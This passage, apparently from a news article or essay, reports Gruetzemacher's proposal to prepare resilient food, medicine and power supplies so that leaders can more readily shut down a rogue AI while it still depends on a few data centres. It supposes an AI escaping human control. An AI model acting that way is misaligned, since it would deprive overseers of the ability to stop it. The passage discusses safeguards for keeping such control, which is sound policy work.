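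Gruetzemacher also recommends making shutdowns easier to bear, for example with more resilient supplies of food and medicine and spare capacity in the power system. Leaders are more likely to order a shutdown while the AI still depends on a few data centres if they expect the harm to be manageable. These preparations would also be useful in other disasters, so governments could justify some of them without agreeing on how likely a rogue AI is.
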